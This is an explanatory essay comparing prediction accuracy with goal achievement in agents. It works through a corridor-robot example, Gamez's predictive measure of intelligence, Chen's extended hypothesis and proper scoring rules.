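# Prediction accuracy and goal achievement in agents with many goals

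## The question and the concepts it needs

Prediction and goal achievement are two of the main abilities researchers use to define and measure intelligence in people, animals and machines. A system predicts well when the probabilities it gives for events are close to the true ones. It achieves goals well when its actions bring about the outcomes it aims for. The two abilities are related, because an agent that knows what its actions will lead to can choose better among them. But a system can predict well without achieving goals, such as a weather model that forecasts a storm accurately but takes no action.

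Researchers have defined intelligence in terms of both goal achievement and prediction. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and distilled from them their own definition, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *P* (Gamez, 2025) bases a universal measure on the rival hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. Gamez also connects the two abilities in a talk abstract, *Prediction and Intelligence*, which closely links success across a variety of environments to predicting the consequences of actions.

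Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, attributes to Gamez the claim that predictive ability and the ability to achieve goals are equivalent in AI agents, and notes that it assumes each system has a single goal. For some systems the claim is nearly true by definition. An image classifier's output is its prediction and its only job is to get the label right, so its accuracy and its success are the same number. Chen asks whether the equivalence still holds when an agent must achieve several different goals or creates new ones for itself, but does not settle this. The answer depends largely on what "many goals" means and on whether one starts from the agent's success or from its predictions.

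### A robot and two corridors

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. In the example used for the terms below, a robot stands at a junction from which two corridors lead to a charging dock. Each corridor has a door that the robot cannot see from the junction. On each trip, the left door is open with probability 0.8 and the right door with probability 0.6, regardless of earlier trips. The robot reaches the dock if the door in its chosen corridor is open, and rolls back to the junction if it is shut. From the dock, either action returns it to the junction.

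Those numbers are the environment's *transition probabilities*, the chances of each next state given the current state and the action taken. From the junction, "left" leads to the dock with probability 0.8 and back to the junction with probability 0.2. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* as P<sub>ss′</sub>(a). They leave rewards out of their description of the environment. Doing the same here lets us use the building in this example for any number of goals.

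A *policy* is the rule by which an agent maps what it has observed to its next action, for instance "at the junction, go left". A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a stated goal as a further input: "if the goal is to reach the dock, go left; if the goal is to catch the right-hand door shut, go right". (A safety inspector might well want the second.)

Richens and colleagues use *world model* to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error. A robot that estimates 0.75 for the left-hand door and 0.65 for the right-hand door has a world model with an error of 0.05. The robot doesn't need to store these estimates in a table, as long as someone could recover them from its policy. Other researchers use the term for an internal representation of the current state alone, such as the robot's record of where it is standing. That is a weaker notion, because such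 a representation need not contain any information about what an action leads to.

Success needs a standard of comparison. If the goal is to reach the dock on the next trip, no policy can do better than 0.8. *Regret* is the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own, so a robot that goes right has a regret of 0.2. The *failure rate*, δ, is the same gap as a share of the best achievable probability, here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For a goal ψ, an agent has a failure rate of at most δ when

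P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best achievable probability of ψ).

The name "failure rate" can be misleading. A robot that goes left misses the dock on one trip in five, but its failure rate is zero because nothing it could have done would have helped.

*Predictive accuracy* is how close an agent's probabilities are to the true ones, so the term needs a measure of closeness. The simplest is absolute error, by which an estimate of 0.7 for the left-hand door is off by 0.1. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez uses the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for two probability distributions that match exactly to 1 for a complete mismatch.

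Outside toy examples nobody knows the true probabilities, so we have to score forecasts against what happened. Suppose the robot's score for each trip down the left corridor is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast of 0.8 for "open" scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty scores 0.8, so this method rewards exaggeration. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is one such rule. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, says it is the only one that also gives the same total whether one treats several forecasts as one big question or as separate ones.

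The last term, *Kolmogorov complexity*, concerns how hard a thing is to predict. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A log of a thousand trips on which the door was always open has very low complexity, because a program that prints "open" a thousand times reproduces it. A typical log of the same length for the left-hand door, which is open about eight times in ten in no particular order, needs a program of roughly 720 bits. Measures of predictive intelligence need a quantity like this because otherwise an agent could score highly by living in a world where nothing changes. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and Gamez approximates it with compression algorithms.

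### What one goal needs and what several need

Suppose the robot only has to reach the dock on its next trip. It then only needs to know that the left corridor is better. A robot with estimates of 0.51 and 0.50 goes left and does as well as any robot can, though it is badly wrong about the left-hand door. A robot with estimates of 0.69 and 0.70 is much closer to the truth about the left-hand door and exactly as close about the right, but it goes the wrong way, with a failure rate of 0.25. So the two quantities can differ even with one goal, as soon as the agent's output is an action rather than the forecast itself. They were identical for the image classifier because its goal was to predict.

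Giving the robot more goals changes what it has to get right. The robot can achieve each goal in the table below in two ways. The count starts with the next trip, so the robot's first move commits it to one of those ways.

| Goal | Chance if the robot starts left | Chance if it starts right | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand door open once, or left-hand door open twice running | 0.64 | 0.60 | Left |
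| Right-hand door open once, or left-hand door open three times running | 0.51 | 0.60 | Right |
| Right-hand door shut once, or left-hand door open four times running | 0.41 | 0.40 | Left |
| Right-hand door shut once, or left-hand door open five times running | 0.33 | 0.40 | Right |

In these cases the robot needs the actual probabilities, not just the fact that left is better than right, because it has to weigh a run of successes in one corridor against a single event in the other. Its estimates lead to the best move in all four rows only if they put the left-hand door between 0.78 and 0.84 and the right-hand door between 0.54 and 0.66. An observer who had never visited the building could work out both ranges just from knowing that the robot chose correctly each time. Richens and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind.

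The set of goals on which an agent must do well is its *goal family*, and the number of sub-goals it must meet in sequence is the *goal depth*, n. The last row of the table has a depth of 5, if each trip counts as one sub-goal. Both matter, as does the failure rate one tolerates. The robot with estimates of 0.51 and 0.50 chooses wrongly in the first and third rows, but the options there have similar chances of success, so its failure rate never exceeds about 6 per cent. Anyone who tolerated a failure rate of 10 per cent would learn very little about its estimates from these four goals. The goal "right-hand door shut once, or left-hand door open twice running" reveals much more. The robot goes right, because it estimates a 0.50 chance of success there and 0.26 on the left, but the true chances are 0.40 on the right and 0.64 on the left. Its failure rate on that goal is 37.5 per cent.

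There is a further choice, between demanding success on every goal and demanding it on average. Richens and colleagues define a competent agent by a failure rate that holds for every goal up to a given depth. Work on training agents more often uses the average, as in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E [ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r(s<sub>t</sub>, g, a<sub>t</sub>) ].

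Here π is the goal-conditioned policy, r is the reward for taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub> when the goal is g, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The expectation E averages over starting states, actions and goals, each weighted by how often it comes up. If the goal that revealed the mistaken robot's error comes up once in a hundred trials, that error lowers the robot's average success by 0.0024. A good average therefore supports a weaker conclusion about an agent's world model than good performance on every goal does.

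### Three meanings of "many goals"

So far someone else has set the robot's goals *one at a time*. On Monday it has to reach the dock, on Tuesday it has to catch a door shut, and each day it can devote all its effort to that day's goal. This is the usual case in research on goal-conditioned agents, and it is the case the table covers. A goal with an "or" in it is still one goal. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The two courses compete for its time, but either one fully satisfies the goal.

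An agent may instead have to pursue several goals *at once*, and these can conflict. Suppose the corridor robot is low on charge on the same trip that the inspector wants to know whether the right-hand door ever closes. If it goes left, it docks with probability 0.8 and learns nothing for the inspector. If it goes right, it docks with probability 0.6 and finds the door closed with probability 0.4. If docking has weight w and the inspection has weight 1 − w, going left is better only when w is above two-thirds. The robot can calculate that threshold from accurate probabilities, but even with perfect forecasts it can't choose a direction without a value for w.

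An agent may also *set its own* goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". In the standard multi-goal problem, as they describe it, engineers fix the set of goals in advance and supply the function that measures progress towards each. An autotelic agent has to come up with both, and it might choose goals that are too easy. Gamez imagines a world that flips at random between 0 and 1, and an agent that adopts as a goal every possible pattern for the next thousand steps. The agent is certain to achieve one of them without doing or understanding anything. The corridor robot could likewise adopt the goal of finding the left-hand door either open or shut. Adding goals like that to the robot's record would raise its success rate without providing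 any information about its estimates.

Varying the goal is also different from varying the environment. Colas and colleagues use "goal" when only the reward function changes and "task" for the whole problem, including the transition probabilities. If the building manager reprograms the left-hand door to open three times in ten, the robot's goal is still to dock, but its environment has changed. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success across a range of both goals and environments, and an agent could succeed across one range but not the other.

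### Two directions of inference

"Does prediction go with success?" runs together two questions that can have different answers.

One can start from success and ask what it implies about prediction. The premise is that an agent achieves certain goals with a certain failure rate, and the conclusion, if there is one, is about which probabilities somebody could recover from the agent. The table was an example. Gamez objects to inferring anything about intelligence from success. Suppose two agents form the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A measure based on rewards ranks the strong one as more intelligent. The objection holds for raw success. It applies less to regret, which compares the agent's success with the best that its own actions could achieve. Suppose the corridor robot has a bad wheel and stalls on half its trips whichever way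 it goes. Its chance of docking falls to 0.4 on the left and 0.3 on the right, but if it still goes left, its regret is still zero.

The other direction, from accurate prediction to success, requires more assumptions. An agent also needs a goal, a way of turning forecasts into a choice, and the means to act on that choice. In Chen's example, two people both predict rain but only one takes an umbrella, so equally good forecasts lead to different results. The goal is the most difficult of these requirements because the forecast doesn't determine it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the goal as a free parameter, because two minds that predict extremely well will tend to make the same predictions, while two that are extremely good at steering events may steer toward quite different outcomes. A robot that has exactly correct estimates and goes right every time looks incompetent to someone who thinks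 its goal is to charge, but if its goal is to catch the door shut, it is doing the best it can.

Acting and predicting also affect each other over time, which makes it harder to study either effect alone. A robot that settles early on the left corridor will keep docking as often as any robot could. But it no longer sees the right-hand door, so any error in its predictions about that door will remain until someone gives it a goal for which the error matters.

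## Intelligence defined as accurate prediction

If intelligence is accurate prediction, a robot that is wrong about the door in the right-hand corridor is less intelligent for it, even if it never uses that corridor and loses nothing by the mistake. Gamez proposed a measure of intelligence based on prediction in 2021 and a further version in 2025. He starts from the bold hypothesis that if we can accurately measure how well a person, animal or machine predicts, we can also accurately measure its intelligence. His formula does not include goals or rewards.

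### How the measure works

Gamez tests a prediction by comparing it with the agent's own later internal states, such as its sensor readings, rather than with the state of the world. He imagines a person, a dog and a small robot in the same room. The robot has only ultrasonic distance sensors, the dog has a keen sense of smell but limited colour vision, and the person can see at a glance that a pattern on the wall is a map. It would make no sense to test the dog on colours it can't see, or the person on smells, so each has to predict what it will itself register next.

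Each forecast is a probability distribution. Say an agent expects one of its internal variables to have the value 35 at the next step with probability 0.7 and the value 37 with probability 0.3, when in fact the two values are equally likely. The Hellinger distance between the forecast P and the true distribution Q is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ<sub>i</sub> (√p<sub>i</sub> − √q<sub>i</sub>)² ).

For (0.7, 0.3) against (0.5, 0.5), the differences between the square roots are about 0.130 and −0.159. Their squares add up to 0.042, the square root of that is 0.205, and dividing by √2 gives a distance of 0.145. The degree of match is one minus the distance, which is 0.855 here and 1 for a perfect forecast.

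The next step is to add up the matches for a whole environment, e:

PM<sub>e</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> [1 − H(P<sub>i,t</sub>, I<sub>i,t</sub>)].

Here P<sub>i,t</sub> is the agent's forecast for internal state i at time t, and I<sub>i,t</sub> is the distribution that actually occurs. The outer sum runs over distinct environment states s, and two states are distinct only if they produce different internal states in the agent. For an agent that can't detect colour, a light that flashes red then green is the same as one that flashes green then red. Because each distinct state counts once, an agent can't raise its total by looking at the same scene for longer.

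It could still do well by living somewhere dull. Gamez therefore multiplies the total by K/L, where L is the length of the agent's predictions when written out in full and K is their length after compression:

PI<sub>e</sub> = (K/L) × PM<sub>e</sub>.

An agent that only ever has to repeat one forecast gets a factor close to zero. But this factor depends on how varied the forecasts are, not on how hard they were to get right. Suppose the true chance of some event is 0.8 in each of a thousand distinct states. An agent that forecasts 0.8 every time is exactly right, but its forecasts compress to almost nothing. Another agent tosses a coin each time to choose between forecasting 0.75 and 0.85. Its average match is slightly worse, at about 0.96, but its forecasts compress much less, so the added noise gives it the higher score.

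To compare agents across several environments, one can't simply add up their scores, because an agent would then double its intelligence by repeating the test in a near-copy of the first environment. The formula for several environments corrects for this:

P<sub>c</sub> = [ K(L<sub>1</sub> + … + L<sub>n</sub>) / (K(L<sub>1</sub>) + … + K(L<sub>n</sub>)) ] × Σ<sub>e</sub> PI<sub>e</sub>.

In this formula, L<sub>1</sub> to L<sub>n</sub> are descriptions of the environments and K(·) is Kolmogorov complexity. Two mazes might each need a program of 100 bits. If they are almost identical, a program of little more than 100 bits produces both, so the factor is about a half, and an agent that scores 10 in each maze gets a total of about 10. If they have nothing in common, the factor is 1 and the agent gets 20.

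The correction works less well on a mixture of similar and different environments. An agent that scores 10 in one maze and 0 in an unrelated one has a total of 10. If the tester adds eight near-copies of the first maze, the factor falls to 200/1,000, but the sum of the scores rises to 90, so the total rises to 18. Gamez accepts that a score is always relative to the environments in the test, but here the total nearly doubles even though the test covers nothing new.

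The subscript c stands for "crystallised". Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, a stored ability to solve problems, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems one hasn't seen before. In this scheme fluid intelligence is the rate at which the crystallised score changes:

P<sub>f</sub> = dP<sub>c</sub>/dt.

An agent that has learned everything it can from its environment therefore has a fluid intelligence of zero, no matter how quickly it learned, until someone moves it to a new environment.

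### The maze and time-series experiments

Gamez tried the 2021 version on a simulated agent in mazes made of walls, empty squares and squares containing a reward. The agent's four sensors detect what is in its current square and in the squares ahead, to the left and to the right. It can turn left or right, or try to jump forward, which fails if a wall is in the way. Before each action, it predicts from past experience what its sensors will register afterwards. If it has no experience of that action in those conditions, it gives every possible reading the same probability.

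Scoring these forecasts required the true probabilities. To find them, the program switched off the agent's learning, made it try every possible movement in every location, and recorded the sensor readings. It then switched learning back on and compared the agent's forecasts with the true probabilities as the agent explored. Fluid intelligence was the slope of a smooth curve fitted to the crystallised score.

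The experiment showed that a computer can calculate both quantities in real time for a small system. It did not show that they measure intelligence, which would require an independent reason to think that one maze agent is more intelligent than another. The exhaustive search for the true probabilities is also impractical in most environments, where Gamez expects testers to rely on estimates from limited measurements. The mazes contained rewards, but a reward was just one of the things a sensor could detect, and the agent gained nothing in P<sub>c</sub> by reaching it. An agent that learned the whole maze and then stopped moving would score as well as one that went on to collect every reward.

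In the 2025 version, Gamez sums the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its "normal environment", and he corrects for the complexity of both the predictions and the environment as the agent perceives it. The 2021 version accounted for the environment's complexity only when a tester combined several environments. He again ran an experiment with an agent in a virtual maze and added one with an agent that makes predictions about time-series data (measurements taken in sequence). As in 2021, the experiments tested whether the calculation is feasible.

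Gamez's larger aim is to put humans, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, so that it makes sense to call one agent twice as intelligent as another. Such a scale needs a zero that means no ability at all, and the 2021 formula doesn't have one. A corridor robot that knows nothing and gives each door an even chance of being open gets a match of 0.77 for the left-hand door and 0.93 for the right-hand door, a total of 1.70 out of a possible 2. Before any correction for complexity, a robot with perfect knowledge would be rated only about 17 per cent more intelligent than this one. He pointed out in 2021 that random guesses earn some credit, and suggested subtracting it. He also noted that an agent whose forecasts are worse than random would then have negative intelligence, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

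### Understanding and the power to act

Gamez leaves goals out because he thinks measures based on goals or rewards, such as Legg and Hutter's, have several problems. People find drinking beer and watching Netflix highly rewarding, but success at either has very little to do with IQ. More intelligent people also tend to choose harder goals, so they may collect fewer rewards. An AI system might increase its own "reward" variable without doing anything in its environment, or give itself goals it can't fail to achieve.

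His example of the heavy rock also shows that raw success rewards strength as well as understanding. Measuring regret instead removes that unfairness to the weak agent, but it doesn't distinguish a weak agent that has a good plan for moving the rock from one that has no idea how to do it. Neither agent can move the rock whatever it does, so the best achievable probability of success is zero for both, and so is their regret. A tester might be able to distinguish them by comparing their predictions, which is an advantage of Gamez's approach.

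When he says the strong and weak agents are equally intelligent, he means that both understand their environment and can develop a plan. However, his measure scores only predictions, not plans. An agent might correctly predict the effect of every push and every lever described to it and still never think of putting a lever under the rock. It would get the same score as an agent that did think of it.

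The measure also depends on the agent's body through its senses. A person and a dog can both watch a ball bouncing around a room and predict its path. The robot with distance sensors detects the ball only now and then, so its readings are very hard to predict. Gamez accepts that systems with more sensors and richer representations of their environment will score higher. Each extra sensor also raises the score by adding terms to the sum over internal states. Two agents that reason equally well can therefore get different scores because one has better eyes, which is a similar problem to scoring them on physical strength.

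Muscles contribute to understanding, just as eyes do. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a scientist who has to design and build an experiment to predict the physical world, and who finds out halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Similarly, an agent too weak to lift a rock can't find out what is underneath. The agent in the maze learned to predict its sensor readings by moving about, and would have learned much less if it couldn't turn.

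### When the output is the prediction

Chen attributes to Gamez the claim that prediction and goal achievement are equivalent in AI agents. This seems to conflict with separating understanding from the power to act, but the two ideas are compatible if the claim covers only systems like the image classifier, in which no further action is needed between the prediction and the result.

Even here, the claim depends on what accuracy means. Suppose two image classifiers label every photograph of a cat correctly, but one gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. They succeed equally often, but if the photographs always show cats, the match in Gamez's formula is 0.49 for the first classifier and 0.84 for the second. The success rate measures how often the top answer is right, while Gamez's formula measures the accuracy of the probabilities.

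The assumption of a single goal matters less than the assumption that the output is a prediction. A system that labels photographs and forecasts rain has two goals, and its success at each is still its accuracy at each. The corridor robot has only one goal, but its success can differ from its accuracy because its output is an action. Gamez's formula shows the same mismatch. The robot with estimates of 0.51 and 0.50 goes the right way, but its total match is 1.71, barely more than that of a robot with no information. The robot with estimates of 0.69 and 0.70 has a higher total, 1.84, but goes the wrong way.

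For agents that act, the equivalence between accurate prediction and success therefore fails even with one goal, before Chen's question about many goals arises. It remains open how much more closely success would track accurate prediction if an agent had more goals, since each new goal adds another way for a bad estimate to make the agent fail.

Including the agent's action in a predictive measure doesn't restore the equivalence. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines a quantity with the name "bi-predictability":

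P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

S is what the agent observes, A is its action and S′ is the outcome. H is entropy, the uncertainty in each variable in bits, and MI is mutual information, here the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. Since that reduction can't exceed H(S′) or H(S) + H(A), P is at most one half. Gamez's score would reach its maximum only if an agent predicted every particle in the universe. The numerator is the sum of MI(S; S′), the information the observation alone gives about the outcome, and MI(A; S′ | S), the information the action adds.

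On trips that start from the junction, the corridor robot always observes the same thing. If it goes left every time, its action adds no information and P is zero. If it chooses a corridor by tossing a coin, its action adds about 0.035 bits and P is about 0.019. Despite its higher P, the coin-tossing robot docks on only 70 per cent of its trips, while the robot that always goes left docks on 80 per cent. Bi-predictability describes how strongly outcomes depend on what the agent sees and does, and an observer can't measure that dependence when the robot always takes the same action, even if that action is the best one.

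### Adding benefit to prediction

Chen thinks prediction alone leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. In one example, a student allows 30 minutes to walk to class and finds after 20 minutes that she is only halfway there. Her ability to predict explains how she knows she will be late, but not why she starts to run. He also objects that if prediction were enough, weather and earthquake forecasting systems would count as intelligent, though most people don't think they are.

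The objection about weather forecasting is the easiest for Gamez to answer. His measure comes in degrees and is relative to a set of environments. He says that machine-learning systems have superhuman scores in their areas of expertise and very low scores elsewhere, and he could say the same of a weather model. The umbrella example is harder to assess because it doesn't say what each person wanted. Someone who enjoys walking in the rain has made no mistake, just as the corridor robot makes none by going right if it wants to find the door shut.

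Chen proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis to cover what prediction leaves out. It defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He divides prediction into two types. Spontaneous prediction is slow and needs no outside trigger, as when someone plans a route to a museum. Reactive prediction is a fast response to an event, such as a truck coming towards you. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good a state is. The agent with the rock lacked the first of these when it failed to think of a lever. Similarly, a student who comes up with ten solutions to a mathematical problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who comes up with one or two, even if both predict equally well whether a given solution will work.

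The benefit has to result from the prediction, so a lucky gain doesn't count. Chen gives no formula for this, but a simple reading is the difference between how often an agent succeeds using its forecasts and how often it would succeed by choosing at random. A corridor robot with perfect forecasts docks on its next trip with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7, a benefit of 0.1. If its goal is to catch the right-hand door shut, the same forecasts raise its chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, a benefit of 0.2. If it can't fail to achieve its goal, the benefit is zero. On this reading, the hypothesis handles the problem of trivial goals, but the value of a forecast still depends on the goal.

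So benefit brings back the dependence on goals that Gamez wanted to avoid. Chen more or less accepts this. He acknowledges that some researchers leave benefit out because observers disagree about it. For instance, whether an animal licking its wound looks intelligent depends on whether the observer thinks licking heals or infects wounds. He replies that the ordinary concept of intelligence already includes subjective elements such as beliefs and desires. He even counts actions that harm the agent as beneficial if they help a family, religion or country that it values more than itself. Benefit then means getting whatever the agent values, which is very close to goal achievement.

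The dependence on power also returns under this definition. In another of Chen's examples, two people predict a good olive harvest. One cuts back on olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses in advance and makes a fortune renting them out when demand is high. Chen takes this as evidence that the second person is more intelligent. But reserving presses takes money, and someone with the same idea but no savings would be in the same position as the weak agent with the rock.

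Chen's proposed test avoids this problem by giving everyone the same body and resources. Humans and AI systems would each do the laundry in a simulated world in which the tester controls the amount and type of washing, the weather and the accuracy of the weather forecast. The tester would measure prediction by asking them when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and would measure benefit by checking how wet the clothes were at the end. Because benefit depends on the agent's goals, the test sets the goal in advance. That is reasonable for a laundry robot, whose owner wants dry clothes, but the wetness score would be misleading for an agent that cared more about saving energy. The tester could still score the forecasts fairly, whatever the agent cared about. Anyone who wanted to combine the two scores into one measure of intelligence would have to decide how to weigh forecasting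 errors against wet clothes.

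## One forecast used for one decision and for many

In one simple setting, there is an exact relation between forecasting errors and the losses from acting on them. Someone has washing on the line and must use a forecast of the chance of rain to decide whether to bring it in. The decision does not affect the weather. Let p be the true probability of rain and q the forecast. Bringing the washing in when the day stays dry wastes effort, a loss of c, where c is between 0 and 1. Leaving it out when it rains causes a loss of 1 − c. The other two combinations cause no loss.

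On average, bringing the washing in costs (1 − p)c and leaving it out costs p(1 − c). The difference is

p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c,

so bringing it in is the better choice exactly when p is greater than c. The number c is therefore both the cost of acting needlessly and the threshold for acting. Since the person knows only the forecast, they bring the washing in if q is greater than c.

### The price of a forecasting error

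The person chooses wrongly only if c lies between p and q. Otherwise, their regret is zero, however bad the forecast. By the calculation above, the wrong choice has an expected loss |p − c| greater than that of the right one. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) proves this as a lemma. The difference is small when c is close to p, because the two options are then almost equally good.

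Now suppose the same forecast goes to many people, whose thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1. On a graph of regret against threshold, regret is zero at c = p, rises in a straight line to |p − q| as c approaches q, and is zero everywhere else. That makes a triangle whose base and height are both |p − q|, so the average regret is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> regret(c) dc = (p − q)²/2,

or half the squared prediction error.

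Say the true chance of rain is 0.7. Ada forecasts 0.6 and Ben forecasts 0.9, so Ada is the more accurate of the two.

| Thresholds of the people who use the forecast | Average regret with Ada's forecast (0.6) | Average regret with Ben's forecast (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.100 |

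Whether a more accurate forecast helps people achieve their goals depends on how those goals are distributed. At a threshold of 0.5, both forecasts lead to the right choice. Ben's error is twice as large as Ada's and, across all thresholds, causes four times as much loss. But if every threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.7, everyone who follows Ada's forecast leaves the washing out when they should have brought it in, while Ben's overestimate does no harm.

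Some comparisons hold for every distribution. A forecast of 0.8 is never worse than Ben's 0.9, because it misleads only people with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8, and Ben's forecast misleads all of them too. Ada's and Ben's forecasts lie on opposite sides of the truth, so which is better depends on the thresholds of the people using them.

The formula can also be used to infer prediction accuracy from success. Ten people with thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 are enough to reproduce the averages in the table's second row. Ada misleads only the person at 0.65, who loses 0.05. Ben misleads the people at 0.75 and 0.85, who lose 0.05 and 0.15. If all ten choose correctly, their forecast must lie between 0.65 and 0.75, whereas a correct choice at 0.5 alone shows only that the forecast is above 0.5. As with the robot's goals, limiting the average regret constrains the forecast less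 than limiting each person's regret. If nobody's regret exceeds 0.005, the forecast is within 0.005 of the truth, but an average regret of 0.005 allows an error of 0.1.

### A scoring rule as a mixture of decisions

Losses in real decisions rarely add up to 1, but *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows how to rescale any choice between two options so that they do. In its example, Alice has a utility of −1 if she takes an umbrella and it rains, −2 if she takes it and the day is dry, −4 if she gets wet, and 0 if she leaves it at home on a dry day. She loses at least 1 if it rains, whatever she does, so that part can't affect her choice. Subtracting it leaves a loss of 2 for a needless umbrella and 3 for a missing one. Dividing both by their total of 5 gives 0.4 and 0.6, so her threshold is 0.4, and the 5 measures how much is at stake.

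A person who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face can give each threshold a weight, equal to how likely a decision with that threshold is, multiplied by its expected stakes. The expected cost of relying on a forecast is then a weighted sum of the costs of single decisions. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events are sums of this kind. As a formula,

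S(q, y) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> S<sub>c</sub>(q, y) w(c) dc,

where y is the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), S<sub>c</sub> is the cost at threshold c of acting on forecast q, and w(c) is the weight on that threshold. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule has a weight function like this, and every weight function produces a proper scoring rule. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper, which means that an honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score.

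The best-known scoring rules differ only in how they weight thresholds. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, weights all thresholds equally. Levinstein illustrates this with a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. The logarithmic score puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.01 as on one of 0.5. The spherical score puts nearly three times as much weight on 0.5 as on thresholds near 0 or 1.

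| Weight on threshold c | Scoring rule | Ada's regret | Ben's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half the Brier score | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 1/(c(1 − c)) | Logarithmic score | 0.022 | 0.154 |
| 1/(2c² − 2c + 1)<sup>3/2</sup> | Spherical score | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| All of it on 0.5 | Cost of one decision | 0 | 0 |

Ada beats Ben under all three standard rules, but the rules don't always agree (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). Suppose the true chance that a house will burn down is 0.05, and two forecasters put it at 0.01 and 0.10. The forecast of 0.01 is closer and has the better expected Brier score, but the forecast of 0.10 does better under the logarithmic score, with a regret of 0.017 against 0.041. The logarithmic score gives great weight to decisions with low thresholds, such as whether to buy insurance, and a homeowner who believes the forecast of 0.01 will turn down policies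 that are worth buying. Which forecaster is more accurate can therefore depend on which decisions the forecasts are used for.

Levinstein doubts that any standard scoring rule fits a real person exactly. In his example, the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 probability of fire affects how much he would pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't affect anything he does. The logarithmic score would still penalise mistaking one of the last two for the other.

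Savage had published an equivalent description of proper scoring rules in 1971. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains it with a graph of an honest forecaster's expected score (higher is better) against the true probability. The curve bends upwards. A forecaster who reports q when the truth is p gets, on average, the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. With equal weights, the curve can be t²/2, which has a height of 0.245 at the true probability of 0.7. The tangents from Ada's and Ben's forecasts have heights of 0.240 and 0.225 there, so the gaps are 0.005 and 0.020, as before. The weight on a threshold is the curvature at that point. For a single decision, the curve is two straight lines meeting at c. All forecasts on the same side of c share a tangent, so they get the same score.

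*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the link between the logarithmic score and individual decisions in a simulated betting game. It measured how far several rules for combining probabilities from different sources fell short of an ideal forecaster. It calculated each shortfall twice, first from the betting results and then by adding up the extra losses at every threshold with the logarithmic weights. The two results agreed to four decimal places. For simple averaging in one of the simulated worlds, both were 0.0891 bits per round.

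People can also choose weights without realising it. A common way to rate a diagnostic classifier is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts the statistician David Hand's result that, for a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities, this measure is also a weighted mixture of the losses from decisions, but with undesirable weights on different kinds of error. A hospital that picks the classifier with the largest area accepts those weights, even if it would weigh a missed tumour against a needless biopsy differently.

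The link between scores and decisions holds for any set of options. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) scores a forecast by the loss a person would suffer by choosing the best action according to that forecast. A dishonest forecast can't reduce the expected loss, because it can't lead the person to a better action than an honest one would. So virtually every decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, though not necessarily a strictly proper one.

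### When one source is better for everyone

We can sometimes rank two sources of information without choosing any weights. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one source more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a person using it can match any combination of expected losses attainable with the other. Each combination lists the expected loss in every possible state of the world, so the definition doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks those states are.

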